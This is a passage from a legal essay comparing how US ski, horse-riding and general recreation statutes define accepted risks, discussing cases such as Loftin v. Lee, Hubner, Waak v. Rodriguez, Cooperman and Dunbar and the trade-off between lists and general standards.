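| Standard of care for the listed duties | That of an ordinarily prudent person | The same |
| Was the padding an adequate warning? | A jury must decide | Normally for a jury, but the family offered no evidence that it was inadequate |
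| Was a notice needed while the gun was off? | Yes, and a jury must decide whether it was in the right place | Yes, with the same factual dispute |
| Did Milus accept the risk? | A jury must first decide whether the gun was properly marked | Yes, because the gun was plainly marked |

The law on the operator's duties changed little between the two opinions. The court called the phrase about snowmaking operations ambiguous in 2023 and unambiguous in 2025, but both times it concluded that a gun can require a notice even when it is off. The opinions differed over the padding because of the evidence. The family's expert had said that the gun should not have been in the middle of a beginners' trail. In 2025 the court observed that the statute regulates how an operator marks equipment, not where it puts it, so the expert had not rebutted Sun Valley's photographs. That seems correct, though the same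 expert evidence had been enough for the court eighteen months earlier.

The more important change concerned the list of accepted risks, which in Idaho includes snowmaking equipment that is "plainly visible or plainly marked in accordance with the provisions of section 6-1103". Once the court had found the gun plainly marked, that rule barred the claim completely, and it no longer mattered whether Sun Valley had posted the notice at the top.

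Laura Milus objected that another section makes operators liable for harm caused by a breach of their duties. She could also have argued that a snowmaking gun without the notice is not marked "in accordance with" section 6-1103, since that section requires the notice too. The reply would be that the notice concerns snowmaking operations on the trail, while marking concerns the machine itself. But the court had explained that the two warnings serve different purposes. A notice at the top lets the skier choose another run, but by the time he sees the padding he can only try to avoid the gun. The court's conclusion allows a resort that pads the gun to omit the notice without being liable for the resulting harm.

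The court said that operators could still be liable for a breach when the injury did not result from a listed risk, but there may be few such cases. Suppose a resort marks a steep expert run with the sign for an easy one, and a beginner follows the sign and falls on the slope. In 1990 an Idaho justice gave a very similar example of a breach for which the operator should be liable. But Idaho's list includes "variations in terrain" without any condition about signs, so under the 2025 reasoning the beginner seems to have accepted the risk. In Colorado she could sue if she showed that the wrong sign had caused her injury.

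## Horse-riding statutes and their exceptions

Forty-eight American states, all except California and Maryland, have statutes limiting liability for horse-related injuries, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Map of Equine Activity Liability Statutes* (2024). Like the ski acts, most of these statutes combine an immunity clause with a list of inherent risks. But the horse lists are short and general, so a case often depends on the exceptions, the circumstances in which the operator loses immunity.

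### The horse industry's campaign

Chief Justice Hecht (2020), writing for the Texas Supreme Court in *Waak v. Rodriguez*, traced the statutes to a national campaign by the horse industry. As states moved from contributory to comparative negligence, horse owners became liable in more cases and spent more on litigation. The industry proposed a uniform act for the states to adopt one by one.

Each state that passed a statute gave others a reason to do the same. *Saying "Neigh" to North Carolina's Equine Activity Liability Act* (Blum, 2001) describes how this happened in North Carolina, where the act's main promoters were the North Carolina Horse Council and the state's Department of Agriculture. The agriculture commissioner told senators that thirty-seven states already had such acts and that North Carolina's show grounds, which competed with theirs for bookings, would be at a disadvantage.

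The other reason was insurance. Blum cites a Michigan court's account of insurers who stopped covering horse rental businesses between 1985 and 1988. By the same account, at least a third of the state's public stables closed in the 1990s because of rising premiums and the cost of keeping horses. The argument was weaker in North Carolina, because the legal change blamed for the premiums, the move away from contributory negligence, had never happened there. A Kentucky insurer that wrote about 150 horse policies a year told Blum it had received one injury claim in twenty years, though this is limited evidence because it comes from one small company.

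The best-supported date for the first statute seems to be 1989, in Washington, which Blum gives on the basis of a 1995 article by Terence Centner. Hecht's reference to a "40-year history" would imply a start around 1980, but he named no statute that old, and he also wrote that more than 25 states had acted in the five years before Texas did in 1995. *State Equine Liability Statutes Pack Lots of Horsepower*, a survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, dates the first statutes to 1991, in Georgia, North Dakota, Oregon and Virginia. The most recent state in the survey was New York, in 2017.

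### Five accepted risks

Walson (2003), in *Detailed Discussion of the Equine Activity Liability Act*, quotes a definition that she found in most of the statutes. It describes inherent risks as dangers that are "an integral part of equine activities", followed by an open list of five:

- The animal's propensity to behave in ways that may injure people on or around it, for example by kicking, biting or bolting.
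- The unpredictability of its reaction to sounds, sudden movements, and unfamiliar objects, people or animals.
- Certain hazards such as surface and subsurface conditions.
- Collisions with other animals or with objects.
- A participant's potential to act negligently, for example by losing control of the animal or riding beyond their ability.

The last three entries resemble those in the ski statutes. The first two have no real equivalent there, because a ski slope doesn't react to the person on it. Most entries in Colorado's ski list name something an investigator could find after the accident, such as a stump, a hydrant or a patch of ice. The first entry in the horse lists names a disposition, and its wording is close to circular, because almost any movement by a horse that injures a rider is behaviour that "may result in injury". A judge therefore can't use that entry to separate ordinary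 accidents from extraordinary ones, as a judge can use "lift towers" to distinguish hitting a tower from hitting a parked car.

Horse accidents also tend to have two causes, the animal's reaction and whatever it reacted to. Suppose a horse throws its rider when a stable hand drops a metal bucket behind it. The reaction is on the list, but the rider will blame the stable hand. A similar problem arises when a horse behaves normally but its saddle comes loose. The list alone gives little guidance on such cases, and the exceptions cover only some of them.

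The horse statutes often protect more people than the ski statutes do. Colorado's ski act lets one skier sue another for a collision, while many horse statutes extend immunity to "any other person". Blum describes a Louisiana case in which the phrase barred a claim between two people at a horse show. A passing horse had brushed against the defendant's stallion, which reared and kicked the plaintiff in the hip. South Dakota's highest court, however, refused to apply the phrase to a telecommunications company after a horse tripped in a cable trench and its rider died, because the company was too unlike the sponsors and horse professionals named beside "any other person".

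### The usual exceptions

Texas and New Jersey have the same five kinds of exception, but they differ on how much fault the rider must show. The current texts are in the Texas Legislature's *Liability Arising from Farm Animals* and the New Jersey Law Revision Commission's *Draft Final Report Relating to Equestrian Activities Liability Act* (2014), which sets out the New Jersey act and proposes changes to it.

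| Exception | Texas | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty equipment or tack | The provider knew or should have known of the fault | The operator knew of it |
| Failure to match rider and horse | No reasonable effort to determine the rider's ability to take part safely and manage the animal | No reasonable effort to determine the rider's ability to manage the particular animal |
| Hidden danger in the land | Known, on land the defendant controlled, with no warning | Known, on land the operator controlled, with no warning sign |
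| Disregard for safety | "Wilful or wanton" | "Negligent" |
| Intentional injury | Included | Included |

If a stable in Texas never inspects its tack (the gear a horse wears, such as the saddle and bridle) and a worn strap breaks, the rider can argue that the stable should have known about the strap. New Jersey's exception for equipment applies only if the stable actually knew the equipment was faulty, so a stable there has a reason not to inspect it.

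The exception for land limits the listed risk of surface and subsurface conditions. It would cover an old well hidden by long grass if the owner knew about it and put up no warning, but not a muddy path that everyone can see. An owner who didn't know about the well would not lose immunity under this exception, even if an inspection would have revealed it.

Wilful or wanton disregard is much worse than carelessness. Blum describes it as an intentional and unreasonable act or omission despite a known or obvious risk, when harm is highly probable. Some riders tie a red ribbon to the tail of a horse that kicks, to warn others. Courts in Georgia and Illinois held that leaving the ribbon off was not wilful or wanton, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the custom was widespread or that a governing body had adopted it.

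The last exception, for intentional injury, hardly seems necessary, because a deliberate assault is clearly not part of riding. North Carolina's legislature left it out, but Blum expected courts to apply it anyway, since otherwise operators would be liable for injuring someone through carelessness but not for doing so on purpose.

### Matching the horse to the rider

Colorado's ski statute makes each skier solely responsible for knowing the limits of their ability. The horse-riding statutes similarly list riding beyond one's ability as an accepted risk, but the matching exception also requires whoever provides the horse to make a reasonable effort to find out what the rider can manage.

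This makes acceptance of a risk depend on the individual rider. Suppose a stable rents the same lively mare to two customers without asking either of them anything, and each falls when the mare shies at a plastic bag. A horse's reaction to an unfamiliar object is on the list, so both falls result from a listed risk. The first customer has ridden for twenty years and would have got the same horse if the stable had asked, so he has no claim. The second has never ridden before and may be able to sue, because the stable might have given her a quieter horse if it had asked about her experience.

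In other sports, courts have been much less willing to distinguish between individuals, as in *Knight* and the Michigan snowboard-rail case. One objection in *Knight* was that a defendant can't know what each plaintiff understood. That objection is weaker for horse riding, because a stable can ask riders about their experience. The stable also usually chooses the horse and knows its habits, whereas a skier chooses the slope.

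The required effort is modest. Texas's statute lets the provider consider the rider's account of her ability, so a rider who exaggerates may lose the benefit of the exception. In a 2018 New Hampshire case that Greenberg Traurig describes, a thirteen-year-old fell during a "free ride" without her instructor present. The exception did not apply because the instructor had taught her weekly for almost two years and knew what she could do.

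The wording of many of the statutes is also ambiguous. They remove the immunity if the operator failed to determine the rider's ability to take part safely *and* to manage the horse. Blum reads most of them to require failure at both, as did a Massachusetts trial court in 1999. But a stable that checks only one has not determined both, so it is at least as natural to read them as removing the immunity for failure at either. The Massachusetts court softened its reading by making the duty continue during the ride. If the horse's behaviour would alert a reasonable professional that the rider can't cope, the professional has to respond.

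### The ride in East Texas

The Texas Supreme Court considered both the list and the matching duty in *Loftin v. Lee* (2011), and Hecht again wrote the opinion. Janice Lee had raised horses for years but had not ridden much. Her friend Terri Loftin, who owned and trained horses, put her on Smash, a twelve-year-old gelding Loftin had bought for her daughter's barrel racing. He seemed calm and gentle to Lee.

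Loftin chose a trail across a neighbour's land that she had ridden the week before. After about an hour they reached a wooded, boggy area. Loftin knew it could be muddy. Lee, riding in front, saw the mud and the hanging vines, and knew that a touch on the flank can make a horse jump. Neither suggested going round. The mud spooked Smash, a vine touched his flank, and he bolted. Lee fell and fractured a vertebra.

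The trial judge ruled for Loftin without a trial, but the court of appeals sent the case back because Loftin might not have done enough to check Lee's ability. Two of the three appeal judges agreed with Loftin that the accident came from an inherent risk.

Lee argued that the Act covered only risks arising from a horse's nature. On her view, a skittish horse was an inherent risk, but a friend leading her into a bog was not, and many trails have neither mud nor vines. Hecht disagreed because the list included land conditions and negligent participants, neither of which is animal behaviour. He added that the common law already protected the owner of an ordinary domestic animal who had not been negligent, so an act limited to animal behaviour "would accomplish nothing". He also reasoned that the legislature would not have needed to exclude faulty tack and poor matching of horse and rider unless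 they would otherwise count as inherent risks.

The court held that a risk is inherent if, "in its general character", it is associated with activities involving horses, even if it is avoidable. Hecht observed that Lee and Loftin could have avoided boggy woods by riding in West Texas, but that some natural feature can spook a horse on any trail, "if not mud and vines, then birds or shadows".

The result depends on how generally one describes the risk. The same accident can be described as a horse startled by vines in a known bog, which is an avoidable danger, or as a horse startled by its surroundings, which is part of riding. The statute does not specify which description to use. Hecht chose the general one, which gives Texas operators protection close to that of the categorical reading the Utah majority rejected for skiing. Under Utah's *Clover* test, Lee might have had a case, because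 riders do not want to ride into a bog and Loftin could have picked another trail.

Hecht gave two examples to show where the immunity stops. If Loftin had accidentally driven a car into Lee as she waited by the stables, the accident would have had nothing to do with riding. But if a horse trailer had struck Lee as she unloaded her horse, the injury would have resulted from an inherent risk. The second example makes the immunity very broad, because careless driving is much the same with or without a trailer. North Carolina's statute excludes motor vehicle accidents from inherent risks, so the question does not arise there.

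His use of the entry for negligent participants is also open to doubt. He said that this entry "alone" refuted the argument that a sponsor's negligence is not an inherent risk. Loftin was a participant because she was riding too, but a stable owner who stays in the office and sends customers down a dangerous path is not clearly one.

### An incomplete check that changed nothing

Lee also argued that Loftin had not asked about her riding. The exception covering that failure, unlike the other four, did not expressly require that the failure cause the injury. Read literally, it could make someone who didn't check a rider's ability liable for any accident that followed, including one that no check could have prevented.

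The court rejected that reading because it would have made a statute meant to limit liability create a new form of strict liability. It held that an incomplete check matters only if it caused the injury, and that the duty to check does not require a formal, searching inquiry. Loftin said she already knew that Lee rarely rode and had seen Lee get on the horse without trouble. Lee did not claim that further questions would have prevented the fall. At oral argument in the Texas Supreme Court (2010), Loftin's lawyer said Loftin had testified that she doubted she could have stayed on the horse herself.

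The causation ruling is sensible, but the court's treatment of the trail leaves the duty to find out what a rider can do rather weak. Lee said that Loftin, given what she knew, should have chosen an easier route. Hecht answered that the Act barred that complaint. If so, an operator must ask about a rider's ability, presumably in order to act on the answer, but may be free to ignore it when choosing a route, unless the choice is wilful or wanton.

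### The rails in the riding ring

New Jersey's courts had a harder statute to interpret, because it denies immunity for "negligent disregard" of a rider's safety. On 3 September 2005, Gloria Hubner went riding with family and friends at Spring Valley Equestrian Center. An employee told her how to steer and to pull back on the reins if the horse began to rear its head. Wooden training rails, called cavaletti, lay on the ground near the centre of the ring. Hubner mounted facing the rails and waited for the others.

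Hubner's horse slowly turned until the rails were behind it, threw its head up and down, and began to back up. She screamed and pulled on the reins. The employee shouted at her to stop pulling, and she did, but the horse went faster, tripped over a rail and fell. Hubner landed on a portable mounting block. Her proposed expert said the centre had been negligent to leave unsecured rails and the block behind the horses.

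In *Hubner v. Spring Valley Equestrian Center*, the trial judge dismissed the claim, but an appeal court revived it under the exceptions for faulty equipment and negligent disregard. The New Jersey Supreme Court reinstated the dismissal in 2010 without dissent. It identified a "latent ambiguity" in the statute, because the list of risks and the immunity clause are broad, but so is the exception for negligent disregard. Taken literally, that exception could "swallow the Act's protections entirely".

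The court resolved the conflict by reading the list broadly and the exceptions narrowly. A rider must show that the operator breached a recognised duty of care, and can't just describe a listed risk as something the operator did. If a stall door falls off its rusted hinges onto a visitor, the operator is liable for failing to keep the premises reasonably safe. If a horse frightened by a loud noise runs into the door and someone is injured, the claim fails because the horse's behaviour was the cause. The court also held that "faulty equipment" means gear that is itself defective, which the rails were not.

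These examples are easy because each has one obvious cause. If a frightened horse bumps a door and the rusted hinges give way, the court's test doesn't clearly settle the case. The test is also somewhat circular, since the court looks for the operator's duties in the exceptions, and one of the exceptions is negligent disregard. The court had a simpler reason to rule against Hubner. Her expert had assumed that the centre placed the rails behind her horse, but she had been facing them until the horse turned round.

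In its 2014 draft, the New Jersey Law Revision Commission proposed turning the exceptions into a list of operator duties, modeled on the state's ski and roller-skating acts. Operators would have to inspect tack regularly and check their land for dangerous conditions. If an operator breached a duty, comparative negligence would apply. The list would have made the duties more definite, but it kept "negligent disregard", which courts would still have had to interpret. The old exceptions were still in force in a copy of the New Jersey Legislature's *N.J.S. § 5:15-9 Exceptions to Limitation On Liability* that was current through most or all of the 2023 laws.

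### The ranch hand and the bull

A list of accepted risks must also define who accepts them. In 2011 Texas extended its horse statute to other farm animals, including cattle, pigs, emus and chickens. Two years later Raul Zuniga, a ranch hand, was moving cattle for his employers, Conway and Marlene Waak, while they ran errands. The last three animals he had to move were a 2,000-pound bull, a cow and her calf. The Waaks came home and found him dead behind the barn, with injuries consistent with trampling.

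His family sued for negligence, and the Waaks relied on the statute. The statute's list of risks included a bull's propensity to injure people, so the parties disputed whether Zuniga had been a "participant in a farm animal activity". The definition covered anyone who engaged in the activity, whether "amateur or professional" and whether or not they paid. In *Waak*, the Texas Supreme Court held, six to two, that the definition did not include ranch hands.

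In *Waak v. Rodriguez*, Hecht reasoned that people call riders in a show amateurs or professionals but don't use those terms for ranch hands, who don't pay to work and seldom work for nothing. He noted that the statute's many examples concerned shows, lessons, rodeos and rides, and that none concerned ranching. He thought the examples after "any person" in the immunity clause likewise limited that phrase to people of a similar kind. Blacklock objected in dissent that this reading makes "any person" mean only some people.

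The dissent reads the words more plainly, since "professional" is an ordinary description of someone who handles cattle for a living. Hecht had also read the statute much more broadly in *Loftin*, where he took the open list as evidence of an "expansive view" of inherent risk.

His stronger argument came from employment law. Texas lets employers opt out of workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured employees regardless of fault. An employer who opts out loses several defences, including assumption of risk, if an employee sues. The Waaks had opted out. If the farm animal statute applied, Zuniga's family would have had neither the insurance benefits nor a negligence claim. Hecht thought it unlikely that the legislature had singled out ranch hands for that treatment without saying so, and suggested that singling them out might be unconstitutional.

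Texas A&M AgriLife, the university system's agricultural agency, reports that a 2021 bill was designed to bring working ranches and injured ranch hands within the Act. Since 1 September 2021, the Act's definition of a participant has expressly included an "independent contractor or employee". The covered activities now include feeding, herding, branding and dehorning, and the covered animals include honeybees in managed colonies. The matching exception refers to "a work activity", so a rancher must make a reasonable effort to determine whether a new hand can manage a bull. Another new section preserves the employer's right to opt out of workers' compensation.

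This puts workers on ranches that opt out close to the position of the axe-factory employee whose claim Holmes rejected in 1900. A ranch hand can still sue under one of the exceptions, but he no longer has an ordinary negligence claim when a listed risk injures him. The argument that he "accepted" the risk from the bull is much weaker than the same argument about Lee, who went riding for pleasure.

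### Signs that name no risks

Texas requires farms and horse professionals to post a warning sign and to put the same words in certain written contracts. The warning states that they are not liable for injuries resulting from "the inherent risks of farm animal activities", and since 2021 it has mentioned employees and contractors. It doesn't list the inherent risks, whereas Colorado's lift-ticket notice lists rocks, trees and bare spots.

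Blum counted twenty-six states that required signs. Only six of them expressly denied immunity to an operator that failed to post one. Courts have been lenient about how signs are posted. In Georgia, the organiser of a fox hunt had put up five signs where the hunt often met and another on a car windscreen, and the court found this was enough for an event that crossed miles of open country. In Michigan, a horse lunged over a stall door and bit a woman who had come to watch a friend's lesson. She had used a side entrance, where a goat had eaten the sign. The court held that the sign at the main entrance was enough because the stable had made reasonable efforts to comply.

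### Whether the exceptions restore the uncertainty

Blum's main criticism was that North Carolina's exception for negligence "virtually swallows" the immunity. A stable that should have known a saddle was faulty was negligent and would be liable with or without the statute, while a stable that had no way of knowing would have won anyway. She applied the same reasoning to the duty to match riders with suitable horses and concluded that the Act might protect operators only against strict liability for vicious horses. When she wrote, at least eighteen states had a negligence exception, and twenty-three others had statutes that did not mention ordinary negligence.

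*Did Equine Liability Acts Save the Horse Industry?* (Sweet, 2011) reports two further complaints. The first is that courts apply the statutes inconsistently. A federal court in Ohio treated a passenger in a horse-drawn buggy as a participant, while a Tennessee court held that carriage passengers were not participants. The second is that owners who have heard of the statute but not its exceptions may neglect their insurance and liability releases.

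Defenders reply that the exceptions leave the core protection intact. The San Saba News column *Texas House Bill to modify Farm Animal Liability Act* explains that even the rodeo champion Trevor Brazile could get hurt on the columnist's 25-year-old children's horse if "something crazy" happened, and that the statute covers this risk. Greenberg Traurig says that operators who lose under the exceptions have typically been grossly negligent or reckless. The firm cites four recent cases, all of which the defendants won, but it chose them to illustrate how broadly the statutes protect. One of the four also went through a full jury trial, which would have been expensive for the defendant.

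Sweet concludes that the statutes helped to keep insurance rates from "skyrocketing", though her evidence is thin. She reports that premiums changed little in Alabama, North Carolina and Virginia after those states passed their acts. All three had kept contributory negligence, according to Blum, so they are a poor test of the statutes' effect elsewhere.

Blum's criticism is persuasive for North Carolina but not for Texas, where ordinary carelessness in choosing a trail isn't one of the statute's exceptions and a judge could dismiss Lee's claim without a trial. In North Carolina a similar claim might well reach a jury. If the jury found that the rider had been careless too, perhaps by riding into mud she could see, she would recover nothing under the state's old negligence rule, not its horse statute.

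## Statutes that define accepted risk without a list

Vermont, Wyoming and Pennsylvania have statutes that protect operators but do not list the dangers that skiers or riders accept. They define accepted risk in general terms or barely at all, and leave the courts to decide what it covers. Courts have applied these statutes to much the same hazards as the statutes with lists, including collisions, stumps and slipping saddles.

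### Three short statutes

The Vermont General Assembly's *Acceptance of inherent risks* (1977) is one sentence long and covers every sport. Participants accept the inherent dangers "as a matter of law", but only "insofar as they are obvious and necessary". That test comes from Cardozo's opinion in the amusement park case. Vermont passed the statute during the appeal in *Sunday v. Stratton*, and it took effect in February 1978.

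A case can still go to a jury despite the phrase "as a matter of law." In *Dillworth v. Gambardella* (1992), reproduced on Justia, the trial judge let the jury decide a case about a collision between skiers, and a federal appeals court approved. The appeals court remarked that the phrase is "of little solace to defendants" as long as someone still has to decide which risks are inherent.

The sentence also does not excuse every careless choice by an operator. In *Estate of Frant v. Haystack* (Vermont Supreme Court, 1994), Martin Frant had skied into a wooden post in the corral where people queue for a lift. The trial judge thought the statute barred his claim even if the ski area had been negligent to use wooden posts. The Supreme Court held that the judge had misread the statute. Colorado's list includes posts, so a judge there could have dismissed a similar claim unless the resort had breached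 a specific duty.

The Vermont General Assembly later passed a separate horse statute, *Equine activities; acceptance of inherent risks* (1995). It limits immunity to risks that are necessary to the activity and obvious to the person injured, so a novice may accept fewer risks than an expert. The California Supreme Court had rejected that kind of test in *Knight*.

Wyoming's general act dates from 1989. WyoFile's *Enjoy Wyoming (at Your Own Risk)* reports that Jackson Hole Mountain Resort and other ski resorts pushed the legislature to pass it. The act names many activities, from baseball and hunting to river floating and horse riding, but no risks. The Wyoming Legislature's *Recreation Safety Act* (2016) defines inherent risks as dangers or conditions that are "characteristic of, intrinsic to, or an integral part of" the activity. Participants of any age accept these risks, whether known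 or unknown, and the operator does not have to eliminate, alter or control them. A negligence claim can proceed only if the injury did not result from an inherent risk.

Pennsylvania's Skier's Responsibility Act, passed in 1980, is even less specific. The legislature found that "there are inherent risks in the sport of downhill skiing" but did not define them. It also provided that the state's comparative negligence rules do not modify the common-law doctrine of voluntary assumption of risk for skiing injuries, so judges have to look to the common law to decide which risks a skier accepts.

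### A collision at the bottom of the hill

On 29 January 1992, Charity Hughes went skiing with her high school ski club at Seven Springs in Pennsylvania. She had finished a run and was heading for the lift through an area where several trails meet when another skier hit her from behind and injured her knee and back. Nobody identified the other skier, and Hughes sued the resort.

The trial judge dismissed her claim, but a divided appeal court revived it. The court doubted, among other things, whether such a collision was inherent in skiing and whether someone making her way to a lift was "downhill skiing".

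In *Hughes v. Seven Springs Farm, Inc.* (2000), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled for the resort. A court must decide whether the plaintiff was engaged in downhill skiing and, if so, whether the risk that injured her is inherent in the sport. The court held that downhill skiing includes boarding, riding and getting off the lift, and skiing back to it after a run. Under a narrower definition, a skier who paused halfway down the slope would no longer be skiing.

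For the other question, the court used a test from a baseball case, under which an operator has no duty to protect people from the "common, frequent and expected" risks of a sport. In that case, a ball from batting practice hit Evelyn Jones as she walked along a concourse inside Pittsburgh's Three Rivers Stadium. She could sue because the danger came from the design of the building. Collisions between skiers at the base of a slope are common and expected, so Seven Springs had no duty to protect Hughes from one.

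The court also discussed what Hughes knew, although this should not matter if the resort had no duty. She had skied for more than two years, had seen others lose control, and was wearing a lift ticket that named collisions with other skiers among the risks. The discussion leaves some doubt about whether a complete beginner would also have lost the case. The legislature had left a list of risks out of the statute, but the resort had put an open list on its ticket.

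*Hughes* took more than eight years to settle a point that Colorado's list covers with the phrase "collisions with other skiers". It is now a precedent, so Pennsylvania has in effect acquired one item of a list. Lawyers can still try to avoid that precedent by describing the next collision differently. In *Crews v. Seven Springs Mountain*, a 2005 Pennsylvania Superior Court case, the injured skier's lawyers asked whether their client had accepted the risk of being hit by a high school student who was snowboarding under the influence of alcohol.

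Pennsylvania operators also rely on releases. According to Sports Litigation Alert's *Employee's Negligence Cannot Supersede Waiver's Protection in Skiing Case*, a trial judge distinguished *Hughes* and found that a skier had not accepted the risk that injured her. The judge still ruled for the Hidden Valley resort because the skier had signed a release.

### Why Wyoming leaves the question to juries

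In May 1991 Marc Halpern went riding at the Mill Iron Ranch while on holiday in Wyoming. His wife had told the owners that he had very little experience, and they had assured her that the horses were docile. A ranch employee held the reins while one of the owners lifted Halpern onto the horse. The horse circled, backed up, bucked, pulled the reins free and threw him, severely breaking his ankle.

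In *Halpern v. Wheeldon* (1995), the trial judge dismissed Halpern's claim because falling is an inherent risk of riding any horse. The Wyoming Supreme Court reversed, holding that a jury had to decide whether the risks Halpern met *while mounting* were inherent in riding. A judge could decide that question only if the parties had no genuine dispute about the material facts.

The court said this was partly because the statute had no list. In states such as Utah and Idaho, it said, a judge can compare the facts with the statutory list and decide the case as a matter of law. Utah was a poor example, because four years earlier its Supreme Court had held in *Clover* that even a listed risk bars a claim only if it is integral to skiing on the facts of the case.

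The Wyoming court accepted that having judges decide would avoid some trials, but it thought many cases would cost just as much because the losing party would appeal. This overlooks that if the Wyoming Supreme Court rules on whether being thrown while mounting is an inherent risk, its ruling settles the question for other ranches and riders. A jury's verdict decides only one case, so another jury can reach the opposite conclusion about an identical fall.

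When Halpern fell, the statute also required that an inherent risk be one that "cannot reasonably be eliminated, altered or controlled". The legislature responded to the ruling by deleting those words, so in Wyoming a danger can now count as inherent even if the operator could easily have prevented it. Juries no longer have to decide whether a risk could reasonably have been controlled, but they still face the harder question of what is characteristic of a sport.

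Operators can still win without a trial when a risk seems clearly inherent in the sport. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming, ruled for Jackson Hole Mountain Resort in two such cases without needing a list that names rocks or stumps. In *Roberts v. Jackson Hole Mountain Resort* (2018), a skier had fallen between two boulders. Recreation Law's *Inherent Risk is the part of any sport* reports that the resort also won *Standish v. Jackson Hole Mountain Resort* (2021), in which a skier had hit a six-and-a-half-foot stump under fresh snow in an ungroomed area.

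### How to describe an accident

A judge who has to decide whether a risk is "characteristic of" riding must first describe the risk, and the description can change the answer. If a rider falls because the guide left the saddle loose, the judge could describe the risk as falling from a horse, which is plainly characteristic of riding, or as falling because the guide left the saddle loose, which may not be.

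The Tenth Circuit tried to deal with this in *Cooperman v. David* (2000). Howard Cooperman, a novice, went on a guided ride near Pinedale, Wyoming, in August 1997. An employee tightened his saddle after lunch. About fifteen minutes later, while the group was stopped, the saddle slid round the horse's belly, and Cooperman fell and hurt his shoulder.

The court held that a judge must describe the risk as specifically as the evidence allows. If the evidence shows only that a horse bucked, the judge asks whether bucking is an inherent risk. If it also shows that the horse's owner was lighting firecrackers beside the horse, the judge asks whether bucking when someone lights firecrackers nearby is an inherent risk.

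Cooperman had evidence that the cinch, the strap that holds the saddle on, was too loose, but it did not help him. His own expert had testified that saddles slip for many reasons, including leather stretching and the horse losing weight through sweat, and that overtightening the cinch is also dangerous. The court reasoned that people tighten cinches by hand and must sometimes misjudge them, so an overly loose cinch is typical of riding. Under Wyoming law, Cooperman had to show that the injury did not come from an inherent risk, and he could not explain why the cinch was loose, which the employee who had tightened it was much better placed to do.

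People do almost everything at a stable by hand, and they sometimes do it badly. If ordinary human error is always characteristic of riding, the immunity covers nearly all negligence.

The instruction to be as specific as possible also can't be quite right. With enough detail, every accident becomes unique, and a unique event is not characteristic of anything, so someone has to choose which facts to include. The court included the firecrackers in its example but would presumably have left out the colour of the horse. The obvious reason is that it is stupid for the owner to light firecrackers next to a horse. But according to a footnote in *Cooperman*, judges should not ask at this stage whether the operator was negligent or could have controlled the risk.

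One could choose the facts by how much they increase the danger, regardless of fault. Firecrackers set off by a stable owner and by a stranger would then count equally. This is more consistent with the footnote, but the owner might be exposed to liability for something outside her control until the case reached the question of negligence.

Another riding case fits the view that liability depends mostly on fault. In *Sapone v. Grand Targhee* (2002), the Tenth Circuit revived the claim of a child who had fallen from a bolting horse. She had evidence that the horse was too big, the instructions were inadequate and the route was too dangerous.

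In *Kovnat v. Xanterra Parks and Resorts* (2014), the Tenth Circuit distinguished two risks in a single fall. Corrine Kovnat mounted a horse at Yellowstone and complained that one stirrup was much longer than the other. By her account, an employee glanced over, said "Oh, it's fine", and walked away. Her saddle later rolled toward the side with the longer stirrup, and she fell and fractured her spine.

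The court dismissed her claim about the cinch because employees had checked it several times and she had no evidence that it was unusually loose. But the court let her claim about the stirrups go to a jury. Adjusting stirrups is also a matter of judgment, but a jury could find that the employee hadn't looked properly, or had seen the problem and ignored it, which the court called an "atypical" risk.

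This distinction between doing a job imperfectly and not doing it is sensible, but it is very close to asking whether the employee was negligent. It also makes the result depend on luck, since Kovnat noticed something wrong before she fell and Cooperman did not.

### The half-pipe at Jackson Hole

A statute that defines accepted risk must describe the activity as well as the risk. In March 2001 Camie Dunbar, an intermediate skier from Florida, skied into a Jackson Hole terrain park, an area with jumps and other built features for advanced skiers. She watched others use the features and decided not to use them herself. When she asked an employee how to leave, he told her to hike back up to the gate or take a "catwalk" he pointed out. She took the catwalk and fell about twelve feet into a half-pipe, a snow trench for snowboarding stunts, badly injuring her pelvis and thigh.

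A twelve-foot drop in the middle of an intermediate run was not an inherent risk of "skiing", but it probably was one of "skiing in a terrain park". The trial judge described Dunbar's activity as skiing in a terrain park and dismissed her claim, saying that she had decided to enter the "rodeo".

In *Dunbar v. Jackson Hole Mountain Resort Corporation* (2004), the Tenth Circuit thought the general description of the risk too broad but also rejected the trial judge's description. Dunbar had entered the terrain park without choosing to use its features. The resort's signs said to look at the features before using them, and she had looked at them. A jury had to decide which risks were inherent in leaving the park by the route an employee had recommended.

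The resort had an arguable case because the route passed signs warning of the half-pipe, though Dunbar and her companions said they hadn't noticed them. Still, the court was right that someone who looks at a danger and decides to avoid it hasn't accepted it. Colorado's list includes freestyle terrain, so a resort there could argue that Dunbar's fall came from a listed danger. She would probably have to answer that the resort had breached a duty about signs.

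### The same saddle under a list

Cooperman's accident would not have been simple to classify under a typical horse statute either. The usual list of five risks does not mention slipping saddles, but it is not exhaustive, so a judge would still have to decide whether a slipping saddle is the same kind of risk as those listed. According to a transcript from Texas Courts, Justice O'Neill asked in a saddle case against a family camp whether the cause of the slip matters. The lawyer said yes and cited *Cooperman*, so even with a list, the argument was again about how to describe the fall.

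The exception for faulty tack would help Cooperman only if a sound saddle that was badly fastened counts as faulty. It does not under the New Jersey Supreme Court's reading in *Hubner*, which requires the equipment itself to be defective. North Carolina's statute does not define "tack", as Blum notes, but its negligence exception would probably cover an employee's carelessness anyway.

Suppose instead that a worn strap had snapped, which the exception plainly covers. Under the Texas and North Carolina statutes, the rider would have to show that the stable knew or should have known about the strap and that it caused the fall. The parties would argue about the strap's condition and the stable's inspections. In Wyoming, they would argue about whether a strap breaking in those circumstances is typical of riding, and would need experts to testify about how often it happens.

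| Cause of the fall | Wyoming's general definition | Horse list with a faulty-tack exception |
|---|---|---|
| Loose cinch, reason unknown | The judge rules for the stable, as in *Cooperman* | The judge decides whether the unnamed risk is inherent and whether "faulty" covers bad fastening |
| Worn strap that the stable should have noticed | Probably a jury question about what is typical of riding | Exception applies in Texas, with a jury deciding any dispute about the stable's knowledge |
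| Employee ignores a complaint about the stirrups | A jury decides, as in *Kovnat* | Possibly wilful disregard in Texas; probably negligence in North Carolina |

The list gives the clearest answer for the strap, because legislators anticipated that problem. It helps much less with the loose cinch, which they apparently did not consider. It also does not always keep a case from a jury, because what a stable should have noticed is also a question of fact.

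### When a list is worth writing

Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule, such as a list, usually costs more to write than a standard, such as a general definition, because somebody has to investigate the dangers in advance. A standard usually costs more to apply, because the parties and the court have to do that work in each dispute. People who want to know the law before they act also pay more for advice about a standard.

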